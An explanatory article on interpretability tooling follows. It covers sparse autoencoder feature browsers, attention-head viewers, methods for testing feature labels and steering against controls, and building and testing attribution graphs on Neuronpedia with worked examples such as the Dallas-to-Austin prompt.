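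Anthropic's 2023 browser covers every feature in 90 SAEs, the largest of which has 131,072. It also includes, as a control, an SAE for a version of the model with randomly shuffled weights, so readers can judge for themselves whether the shuffled model's features look equally meaningful. If they did, the meaning would probably come from patterns in the text and not from anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues found that many of these features respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and they couldn't make much sense of the others.

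However, the paper doesn't offer the model or SAE weights for download, so readers can't enter new text or compare the features' directions. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appear with the paper, had to train an SAE on a different one-layer model to replicate the work. The main results held up, but over half of Nanda's features formed a cluster that fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, the numbers an SAE uses to detect a feature. On one input, 95% of them fired together. In a browser, each would have its own page and look like a separate rare feature, and a reader would need the weights to discover that they were near-duplicates.

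Anthropic withheld more for *Scaling Monosemanticity* because Claude 3 Sonnet is a commercial product. The paper shows examples from the 20 that activate each feature most strongly, and clicking the feature's number opens a larger random sample, so readers can check whether the paper's examples are typical. They can't test new sentences, though. Anthropic also used a simplified tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) instead of Claude's own, so readers can't check exactly whether a feature fires on a particular token of a word.

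OpenAI published its viewer two weeks later. According to a note on the site, quoted by Willison (2024) in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, only 65,536 features are available, and the examples come from an uncopyrighted version of The Pile, not from OpenAI's internal training data. That is about 0.4% of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 SAE. A reader who searches for a concept and finds nothing learns very little, since the feature could be among the other 99.6%. The viewer has a button that opens a random feature, but it samples only the published ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the note how it selected them, so readers can't use the viewer to test claims about the typical GPT-4 feature.

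The substitute corpus also lacks The Pile's collections of film and video subtitles and two of its book collections, so features that respond to spoken dialogue or fiction may have unrepresentative examples. But the corpus isn't necessarily the reason a feature's examples look strange. Willison found feature 5140, which appeared to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. The training data might have revealed a common thread, such as reporting to an authority, or the feature may have none. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many features fire with no clear pattern and that its researchers lacked good ways to check interpretations. OpenAI released the SAEs and code for GPT-2 Small as well as the viewer, so anyone can rerun those features on any text, but it made no such release for GPT-4's features.

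Google made the opposite choice with Gemma Scope in August 2024. It released the SAE weights for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of the largest, and Neuronpedia hosted an interactive demonstration. Google did this because the cost of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry. Most of these SAEs cover models before instruction tuning, so researchers studying how a chat model behaves may need the smaller set that Google trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model. Gemma Scope 2 reduces this problem, since its pages cover the Gemma 3 models both before and after instruction tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the sizes of these models as 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

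With the weights, a reader can replace the corpus, lower the threshold for a rare feature or look for duplicates like Nanda's. The main thing Google didn't release is the text it used to train Gemma, so a reader can't establish how often a concept appeared in training, or whether a feature that seems to recognise a particular document reflects memorisation. The web pages can also lag behind the weights. In late January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported that the Gemma Scope 2 weights were final but that Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some models, so a missing page at that stage was not evidence about the feature.

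### The same design for attention heads

The features described so far summarise the activations at one token. Language models also contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of one over that token and the ones before it. Across all tokens, these weights form a grid called the head's attention pattern. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser for these patterns built at Anthropic. Neuronpedia added the browser in June 2026 for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

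The steps for building a browser for attention heads are nearly the same as for features. In Anthropic's public code repository *headvis*, a script runs the model over a corpus once, sorts passages into ten bands by the strength of the head's attention, and saves samples from each. A head's page lists the tokens it most often attends from and to, instead of promoted output tokens. Each passage takes more storage, because a head produces a number for each pair of tokens. In a passage of 512 tokens, each token can attend to itself and all earlier ones, which makes about 131,000 numbers per head. Anthropic recommends saving only the largest values in each row or those above a threshold.

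A model has far fewer attention heads than features, so a visitor can search heads by measurement instead of by label. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open-weight model, has 192 heads, eight in each of its 24 layers. Neuronpedia's head finder ranks them by quantities calculated in advance. One of these, the induction score, identifies heads that help a model repeat earlier text. If a passage contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B, which the model can then predict. The score is the average attention on pairs of tokens that fit this pattern. Lin and Chanin used it to find a head that helps repeat the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata". Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page has the same search for a much larger model, and also scores heads on attention to the previous token, attention to the current token and how widely they spread their attention.

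A head with a low induction score may still do something similar to induction, because the score counts only exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently matching the rhyme. Other heads match words across languages or pair "aunt" with "uncle". The finder is best for locating candidate heads, and the visitor then has to read their attention patterns.

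The top-activating examples for an attention head can also fail to show everything the head does. Earlier work had identified a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku select the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the head's top-activating passages contained such a question. Luger and colleagues concluded that the head has the broader role of finding whatever the model is about to mention. Another head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its top examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, strong attention stopped after 1986.

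New input was even more important for a head that attends between places. Its stored examples were confusing, so the researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, including one that didn't. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Many of the stored passages still didn't clearly fit this pattern, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of what the head does.

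Anthropic's internal version of HeadVis lets a user type such sentences and rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Luger and colleagues list both functions as missing from the public release. The repository specifies how a custom-text function should exchange data with the web page, but users have to write that function for their own model. Anthropic's hosted demonstration covers only some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads and has saved analyses for a few examples, so outsiders can't repeat the city experiment on that model. They can repeat it on an open-weight model. Neuronpedia also offers its saved measurements and passages for download. It generated all of them from the uncopyrighted version of The Pile, even for instruction-tuned models such as Gemma 3 27B. A head that mainly links a user's request to the model's reply may therefore have few examples that show its role.

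## Checking whether a feature does what its label says

The label on a feature page can be wrong even when every number on the page is correct. A language model usually writes the label from a small sample of examples, and often nobody checks it. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Anyone who wants to rely on a label should therefore test it first.

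### How language models write and score labels

OpenAI introduced the standard method for scoring a neuron's label in 2023. GPT-4 writes a short description of the neuron from passages of text and the neuron's activations on them. GPT-4 then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score reflects the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

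OpenAI ran this check on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions, roughly 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Some of the low scores are probably due to the neurons rather than the descriptions, since no short description fits a polysemantic neuron. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them.

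Even a perfect score measures only how well a label predicts when a neuron fires. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely next or help the model count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use two tests that take less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In detection, a language model reads the label and predicts which passages the feature fires on. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on them. Both tests are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a true example ranks above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

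These scores depend on which false examples are used. If they come from random text, the label "colours" can score almost as well as "red" for a feature that fires only on red, because random passages seldom mention any colour. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a stricter design to describe sets of tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 receives 30 tokens from the set and 30 from outside it, and writes a rule of at most 20 words. The outside tokens match the others in length, frequency and whether they are English words, so a rule can't score well by relying on those properties alone. The model then applies the rule to new tokens in a separate query.

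Neuronpedia once tried to get better labels by running a game in which people described neurons and a language model scored their descriptions. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players submitted over 10,000 descriptions and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Players may have picked neurons they found easy or ones that GPT-4 had plainly got wrong, so this doesn't show that people and GPT-4 were equally good at the task. It is also weak evidence about labels from current models, which are much stronger than GPT-4. Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question.

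The site's older labels mostly came from a method based on OpenAI's, which showed the language model a feature's top-activating examples but not its effects. In June 2025, Lin introduced a method that also lists the output tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. For example, under the old method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one Gemma-2-2B feature "citation numbers". In the stored examples, the token after the strongest activation was always "8", and the new method produced the label "say 8". The old label for another Gemma-2-2B feature was a mix of locations, political words and code. The tokens that feature promoted were all cities, and the new label is "cities".

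The new labels are more useful, but they are a different type of claim from the old ones. "Cities" describes what the feature promotes, and the old label may have fairly described when it fires. "Say 8" needs more evidence. The tokens that this feature promotes most have nothing to do with 8, so the label rests entirely on what came next in the stored text. But the list of promoted tokens ignores later layers, so it doesn't refute the label. A better test would be to set the feature to zero just before an 8 and see whether the model's prediction of 8 gets weaker.

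Lin also warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns that run over longer passages, because it often works from lists of tokens without their full context. Lin had not yet found an example of this.

### A procedure for testing a label

The following steps work on any feature page that accepts new text. Steering also requires a tool that can alter the model.

1. Write the claim so that it could fail. "Red" might become "fires on words for the colour red, and on little else". This gives two quantities to estimate. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the description, and recall is the share of matching text on which it fires. For a label like "say 8", the claim is that the feature makes that output more likely.
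2. Read weak and random examples as well as the strongest, and use the histogram to see how common each level of activation is.
3. Enter text that should trigger the feature but avoids the usual words, and text that uses those words in another sense.
4. Run the same sentences through a search of all the features, and see which others fire.
5. Steer with the feature, then repeat the run with a control direction that changes the activations by the same amount.
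6. Record the link, the exact text, the activations and every setting.

Johnny Lin worked through several of these steps while searching about 325,000 features from an SAE release for GPT-2 Small for one that represented the colour red and not just the letters. A search for the single word "red" returned a feature whose strongest example was the middle of "Credentials". It fired on the token "red" in web domains and parts of words. Only about 35% of its firings concerned the colour, so Lin ruled it out.

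Lin then searched for "My favorite color is red." and sorted the results by their activation on the last word. One feature had the automatic label "the color adjective 'red'", and its strongest examples included "red jumpsuit". It also fired on "rediscovered" and "redraw", so the label was wrong.

Another candidate, feature 22004 in layer 1, did better. All its strongest examples used "red" as a colour, such as "red door" and "shimmery red". The feature could therefore represent either the colour or just the standalone word "red". To test this, Lin copied the strongest example and changed "red" to "crimson". The feature fired less strongly, but it still fired most on "crimson", even though the passage mentioned many other colours. It also fired on "crimson" in a short new sentence.

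This is good evidence against both "the word red" and "any colour", but one synonym is too few to estimate recall, or how often the feature misses. Even if a feature fires on ten out of ten matching sentences, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, since a feature with that miss rate would still fire on all ten about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 out of 30, the limit falls to just under 10%. A fuller test of the red feature would include "scarlet" and "ruby", along with uses of "red" for debt or political parties. The claim should specify before the test whether those last uses count.

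Testing a feature on new text can also show that its label is wrong even when every stored example fits it. For another feature in the same release, all 20 stored examples contained "love", and GPT-4 labelled it accordingly. When Lin replaced "love" with "like", the feature stopped firing, but it fired on "hate". A feature for affection should have fired on "like" and not on "hate".

Lin also checked whether any single neuron did the same job as the red feature. The first neurons related to colour appeared halfway down the search results, and most responded to colours in general. The best candidate, neuron 553 in layer 2, was clearly worse than the red feature. In a second test, Lin compared the top 25 features and top 25 neurons for a passage about the *Odyssey*. All 25 features matched a word in the passage, one only approximately, compared with four of the neurons. However, Lin mostly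 counted a match when the strongest tokens agreed, which favours features for single words. Also, 22 of the 25 features came from the first layer. Features did better than neurons in every layer, but by less in later layers.

Lin's test of red did not include steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out a common version, which sets the feature to a new value α and adds back the part of the activations x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If x̂ is the original reconstruction, f(x) the feature's original activation and d its direction, the result is

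x′ = x̂ + (α − f(x))d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − f(x))d

The SAE's errors cancel, so the only change is a shift along d, the feature's direction. A large shift in almost any direction can disrupt a model's output, so an odd continuation is weak evidence for the label without a control. A suitable control is a shift of the same size along another direction, such as that of a randomly chosen feature. For a feature labelled "red", a reader could steer the model on "The car was painted" and compare how much each direction raises the probability of "red".

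To keep a record, a reader has to copy the sentence and the activation from each test by hand, because saving the page's address isn't enough. For steering, the record should also include the strength, the sampling settings and the total number of outputs, counting those that didn't show the effect.

### Patterns that change with the text

The stored examples can mislead even a careful reader. In the 2021 paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google gathered 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, novels and two Wikipedia collections. They took the ten sentences with the highest activations and asked two annotators whether they had anything in common. The annotators didn't know whether the sentences they saw were top-activating or randomly selected.

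Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and for only 4 of 29 random selections. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which were not expected to be meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and have something in common. In a second collection, different sentences lie furthest along the same direction. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

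Some patterns were real. The researchers divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This held for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs in a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. The study looked at neurons and used one activation per sentence. SAE features may be less vulnerable because they are inactive on most text, but their pages still usually use text from one corpus.

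Entering new text guards against this problem if the text comes from other kinds of writing, such as fiction, code and chat. Editing a stored example, as in Lin's first crimson test, protects less because most of the original context remains. Reading weaker examples doesn't help much either, since they come from the same corpus.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high label score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to label 100 features from each SAE and perform the fuzzing test.

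The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual representation in a trained model with fresh random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test therefore measures something, but an untrained network can also score well on it.

This is probably because even a random network represents the same token consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "Security", and a language model can easily label it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but generally stayed lower in the random models. They conclude that average scores can't establish that SAEs find something real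 in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there.

Testing synonyms helps avoid mistaking such a single-token feature for a concept. If every token's representation is random, "crimson" will resemble "red" only by chance. However, one of the random versions kept the trained token representations, in which related words may already be similar. Lin's red feature comes from an early layer, so the crimson test shows that it covers more than one word, but not that the model's layers did much to produce it.

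*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a harder problem by keeping the trained model and making parts of the SAE random. In one version, every feature direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the comparisons the paper highlights, SAEs with random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, and normal SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit specific facts in the model, SAEs with random parts scored 0.73, and normal ones scored 0.72.

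"Random" is slightly overstated, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the SAE trained normally. Still, no step on a feature page fully guards against this problem, since a feature can pass tests of both its inputs and its effects even if the SAE as a whole is hardly better than one built around random directions. Readers can still use such a feature, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. Getting that evidence requires training a partly random SAE on the same model as a comparison.

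### Features that miss what their labels cover

A feature's page shows only text where the feature fires, so it can't show matching text that the feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. For each feature, they showed 15 examples to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the feature fire.

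Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad test texts don't seem to be the cause. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that were real examples.

The true rate of unreliable features could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens and features that needed more context than a short snippet. These exclusions removed about 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. Tian and colleagues also found that features became less reliable on average as SAEs grew larger, so a browser with more features may have more specific labels but less reliable features.

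Absorption is one known cause of a feature failing to activate on text that matches its label. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so on algebra texts it may activate only the algebra feature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple case in which a general feature fires on seven out of ten matching tokens, a recall of 70%, and more specific features cover the other three. The general feature's page would not show why it missed those three.

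Users can catch these misses by entering text that should trigger the feature. Tian and colleagues found that new sentences work better when based on the examples than on the automatic label. When they added labels to the instructions in early trials, the resulting texts triggered the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

To find out why the feature missed some text, the reader can then check which other features fire there. If a more specific feature does, absorption is a likely explanation, and the reader can study the two features together. Sometimes there is no such feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested SAEs for features that detect a token's first letter. In one type of SAE with fewer than about 50 active features per token, the best features covered only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other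 feature covered the rest.

These gaps matter most when someone wants to use a feature as a monitor. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on only half of such requests, its failure to fire on a new request would be poor evidence that the request is harmless. Researchers could still use the feature to learn something about how the model handles the half it fires on.

### Steering results that depend on the comparison

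Steering can show that a feature affects the output, but a striking result may be less impressive when compared with that of a simpler method. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four SAEs, covering two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and had another language model write texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, like the "red" for debt that a reader might test by hand.

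Wu and colleagues tested how well each labelled feature detected its concept and found an average AUROC of 0.695. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the average rose to 0.917 on new texts. So in many cases the SAE contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label, which is another reason to search for other features. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and difference-in-means scored 0.942. Difference-in-means computes a concept's direction as the average activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

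For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Average steering score in AxBench |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
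| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Choosing a feature that better detected a concept didn't improve steering. Confirming when a feature fires therefore doesn't show that raising it will produce the same concept, and a failed steering test doesn't refute a label that describes which inputs activate the feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained at least part of the result, since automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts.

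Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They ignored the automatic labels and used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's firing separated posts with the tag from posts without it. They removed tags that had too few posts, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

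These features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench for several forums, but not as well as prompting. A random sample of 100 Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as in the original study. Without the filter for effects on the output, the selected features performed only modestly worse.

The two studies are compatible, because they sampled different features. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from Neuronpedia's list, which is closer to what a visitor does when picking a label from a search page. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strongest matches for common topics, which is closer to testing many candidates and keeping the best. The way each study set the strength probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned it for each feature and say that AxBench used one value for all of them, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each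 concept.

A control direction helps distinguish a specific effect from general disruption, but it can't show that steering works better than a prompt. Anyone who wants a practical way to control a model would need to test a prompt too. It also helps to read the outputs instead of relying on a language model's ratings. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's runs with a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the language model judging the output gave it zero for including the concept. A person could see that the feature had worked and that "muscle training" would have been a better label.

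## Making and testing an attribution graph in a public interface

Steering with a single feature can show that the feature affects the output, but not what made it active or whether the model used it to reach a particular answer. An attribution graph is a hypothesis about both for one prompt. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, open-source code for making these graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the code as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a web interface that requires no installation.

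### From a model to a graph

The method replaces the MLP in every layer with transcoder features and keeps the model's attention heads. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature reads the input of one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the type Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through neurons instead of transcoder features.

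CLTs produce shorter graphs because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced it to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, as they did in the per-layer graph. If the original model also works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

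Transcoders never reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly. For each prompt, the code calculates the difference at every layer and token and adds it back as a fixed quantity, so that the substitute matches the original model on that prompt. These quantities are the error nodes.

The next step is to make the connections between features linear, so that doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on the next one. Two other parts of the model make them nonlinear. Attention uses the activations to set how much each token draws on each earlier token, and normalisation divides the activations at a token by their overall size. A change in one feature would alter both, so its effect on another feature would depend on the model's other activations. The method therefore records the attention patterns and normalisation factors on the original prompt and holds them fixed, which leaves only multiplication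 by constants and addition between one feature and the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the code does this by detaching the patterns and factors from the gradient calculation, which then treats them as constants.

The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w is a connection strength. For a per-layer transcoder,

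w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here dₛ is the direction the source writes in, eₜ is the direction the target responds to, and J combines all the routes between them through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. For a CLT feature, the code sums this quantity over the layers the feature writes to. One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all its incoming edges, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features.

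### A toy graph with numbers

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph has two input tokens, three features, one error node and one output, the score for "Austin". The numbers here are invented and leave out the fixed offsets that real features have.

| Source | Target | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas feature | 8 | 80% |
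| Error node | Texas feature | 2 | 20% |
| "capital" | Say-a-capital feature | 4.5 | 90% |
| "Dallas" | Say-a-capital feature | −0.5 | 10% |
| "capital" | Factual-statement feature | 1 | 50% |
| Error node | Factual-statement feature | 1 | 50% |
| Texas feature | "Austin" | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 50% |
| Say-a-capital feature | "Austin" | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 30% |
| Factual-statement feature | "Austin" | 2 × 1 = 2 | 20% |

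The edges into each node add up to its value. For instance, the Texas feature has incoming edges of 8 and 2 and an activation of 10. The shares are calculated from the edges' absolute values, so an inhibiting edge also counts as influence.

A node's influence on the output is the sum over all routes to it, where each route counts for the product of its shares. "Dallas" has a route through the Texas feature and another through the say-a-capital feature, so its influence is

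0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43

In the same way, "capital" has an influence of 0.37 and the error node 0.20. The three features each have one edge to the output, which gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. For real graphs, the code puts the shares in a matrix M and computes

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M covers routes of one step, M² covers routes of two steps, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the code prunes it. The example in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps 0.8 of the node influence and 0.95 of the edge influence. The influences in the toy graph total 2.0. The top four nodes (Texas, "Dallas", "capital" and say-a-capital) account for 1.6, or 80%, so the code removes the factual-statement feature and the error node. It then recalculates the shares and scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the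 influence of its target. The inhibiting edge from "Dallas" has under 2% of the total score, so the code removes it too. Two chains remain, one from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" and one from "capital" through say-a-capital to "Austin".

The pruned graph shows no error node, although a fifth of the influence began at one. Readers can detect this by looking up two scores for the unpruned graph. The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at input tokens instead of error nodes, which is 0.43 + 0.37 = 0.80 in this toy graph. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to influential nodes, and is 0.90 here.

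Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one of their acronym prompts, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, with the removed nodes counted as errors. Their default of 0.8 left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 0.7 left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. They chose the default by hand to keep graphs readable, so a path that appears at one threshold but not at a slightly stricter one is worth checking further.

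### The Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page opens on a saved graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model is Gemma-2-2B, and the features come from Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. A reader can make a new graph for the same prompt and study it as follows.

1. Generate the graph. Click "+ New Graph", choose the model, enter the prompt and click "Generate Graph". Check first that "Austin" is among the output nodes. The code traces at most the ten likeliest next tokens, and fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
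2. Set the pruning. Start with a strict threshold to see the main paths, then loosen it to see what was missing.
3. Read the features. Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs, its top-activating examples and the tokens it promotes. The labels need the same checks as on any feature page. For layers 16 to 25, Lin generated the default labels with the newer labelling method, so labels there may describe what a feature promotes and not what activates it.
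4. Pin the important nodes and group those that play the same role. Pinned nodes appear in a separate panel as a smaller graph, and each group (a "supernode") can have its own name.
5. Copy the link, which records the pins, groups, names and thresholds.
6. Steer the groups to test the proposed path.

The link that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas graph shows a finished analysis with a pruning threshold of 0.6 and 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them in five groups. The Texas group has six features from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas". The group for saying a capital city has four features at the last token, "is". One of these is the feature that Lin's newer method labelled "cities". Its identifier, 21_5943_10, gives the layer, feature number and token position.

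Grouping features takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym they were studying. On another prompt those differences might matter. They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Manual analysis is also slow. A post called *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate that an experienced user needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form groups automatically and display them on Neuronpedia.

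Readers can also upload graphs made elsewhere. Neuronpedia's validator lists errors and missing fields in a graph file. Early uploads included a graph for GPT-2 Small from the AI company Goodfire and one for another small model from the research group EleutherAI.

### Testing the proposed path

The Dallas graph suggests that the model first identifies Texas and then finds its capital. Lin (2025) tested this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* by suppressing one group at a time. The model answered "Texas" with the "capital" group suppressed, and "Albany", the capital of New York, with the Texas group suppressed. In both cases, it seemed to lose only the suppressed step.

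Lin also steered with a feature that was not in the graph. To do this, the user clicks "+ Add Feature", searches for a California feature, preferably in the later layers, chooses a token position and sets a strength. The model then answered "Sacramento". Lin called results like these strong evidence but not proof.

Hanna and colleagues measured a similar swap. They found the California features in a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%. Anyone repeating this will probably get different numbers, because the plotted probabilities are for a differently worded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and the experiment used a cross-layer transcoder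 (CLT) with 2.5 million features, whereas the graph behind the published link uses per-layer transcoders.

These results fit the proposed path, but a fair test also checks for results that would count against it. "Dallas" might promote "Austin" directly, perhaps because the two cities often appear together, while the Texas features contribute nothing. Suppressing the Texas features should then leave "Austin" about as likely as before. The California features might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A reader could test this by adding them at the same strength to the prompt "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Los Angeles", the original swap would be weak evidence for an intermediate step. The proposed path would also be less plausible if equally large changes along unrelated features lowered the probability of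 "Austin" just as much, or if swapping in other states seldom produced their capitals.

It helps to write down such conditions before steering. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions in a 2026 study of whether models plan rhymes: the model had to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation had to affect whether the word appeared.

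Some results that seem to confirm a graph are nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, which excites C, which promotes the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, suppressing A has to reduce the input to B, because the experiment uses the same connections that the code used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the effects on C and on the answer as the real test. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the effect look larger than it would with a typical range, so readers who do the same should say how many ranges they tried.

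### When suppressing a feature changes little

A test can fail even when the graph is right. In the toy graph, "Austin" has a score of 10, and the Texas feature contributes half of it. If the next-best answer has a score of 4, setting the Texas feature to zero still leaves "Austin" on top with 5, so the answer doesn't change.

The model may also compensate for the loss of a feature. Suppose it has a second Texas feature that the first one normally inhibits. When the first is set to zero, the second becomes active and adds 3 to the score, so the score falls only from 10 to 8. Someone who saw only this result would think the first feature hardly mattered. They couldn't learn about the second feature from the graph, because it shows only the features that were active on the original prompt.

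Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the answer, and they suspect that their experiments capture only part of the mechanism. In the toy graph, multiplying the Texas feature by −1 changes its contribution from +5 to −5, so the score for "Austin" falls to 0, or to 3 with compensation, and is below its rival's in both cases. The number of features in a group also matters. In their acronym example, suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect at −1 and a visible one at −5, partly because that group had one feature while "say D_" had six.

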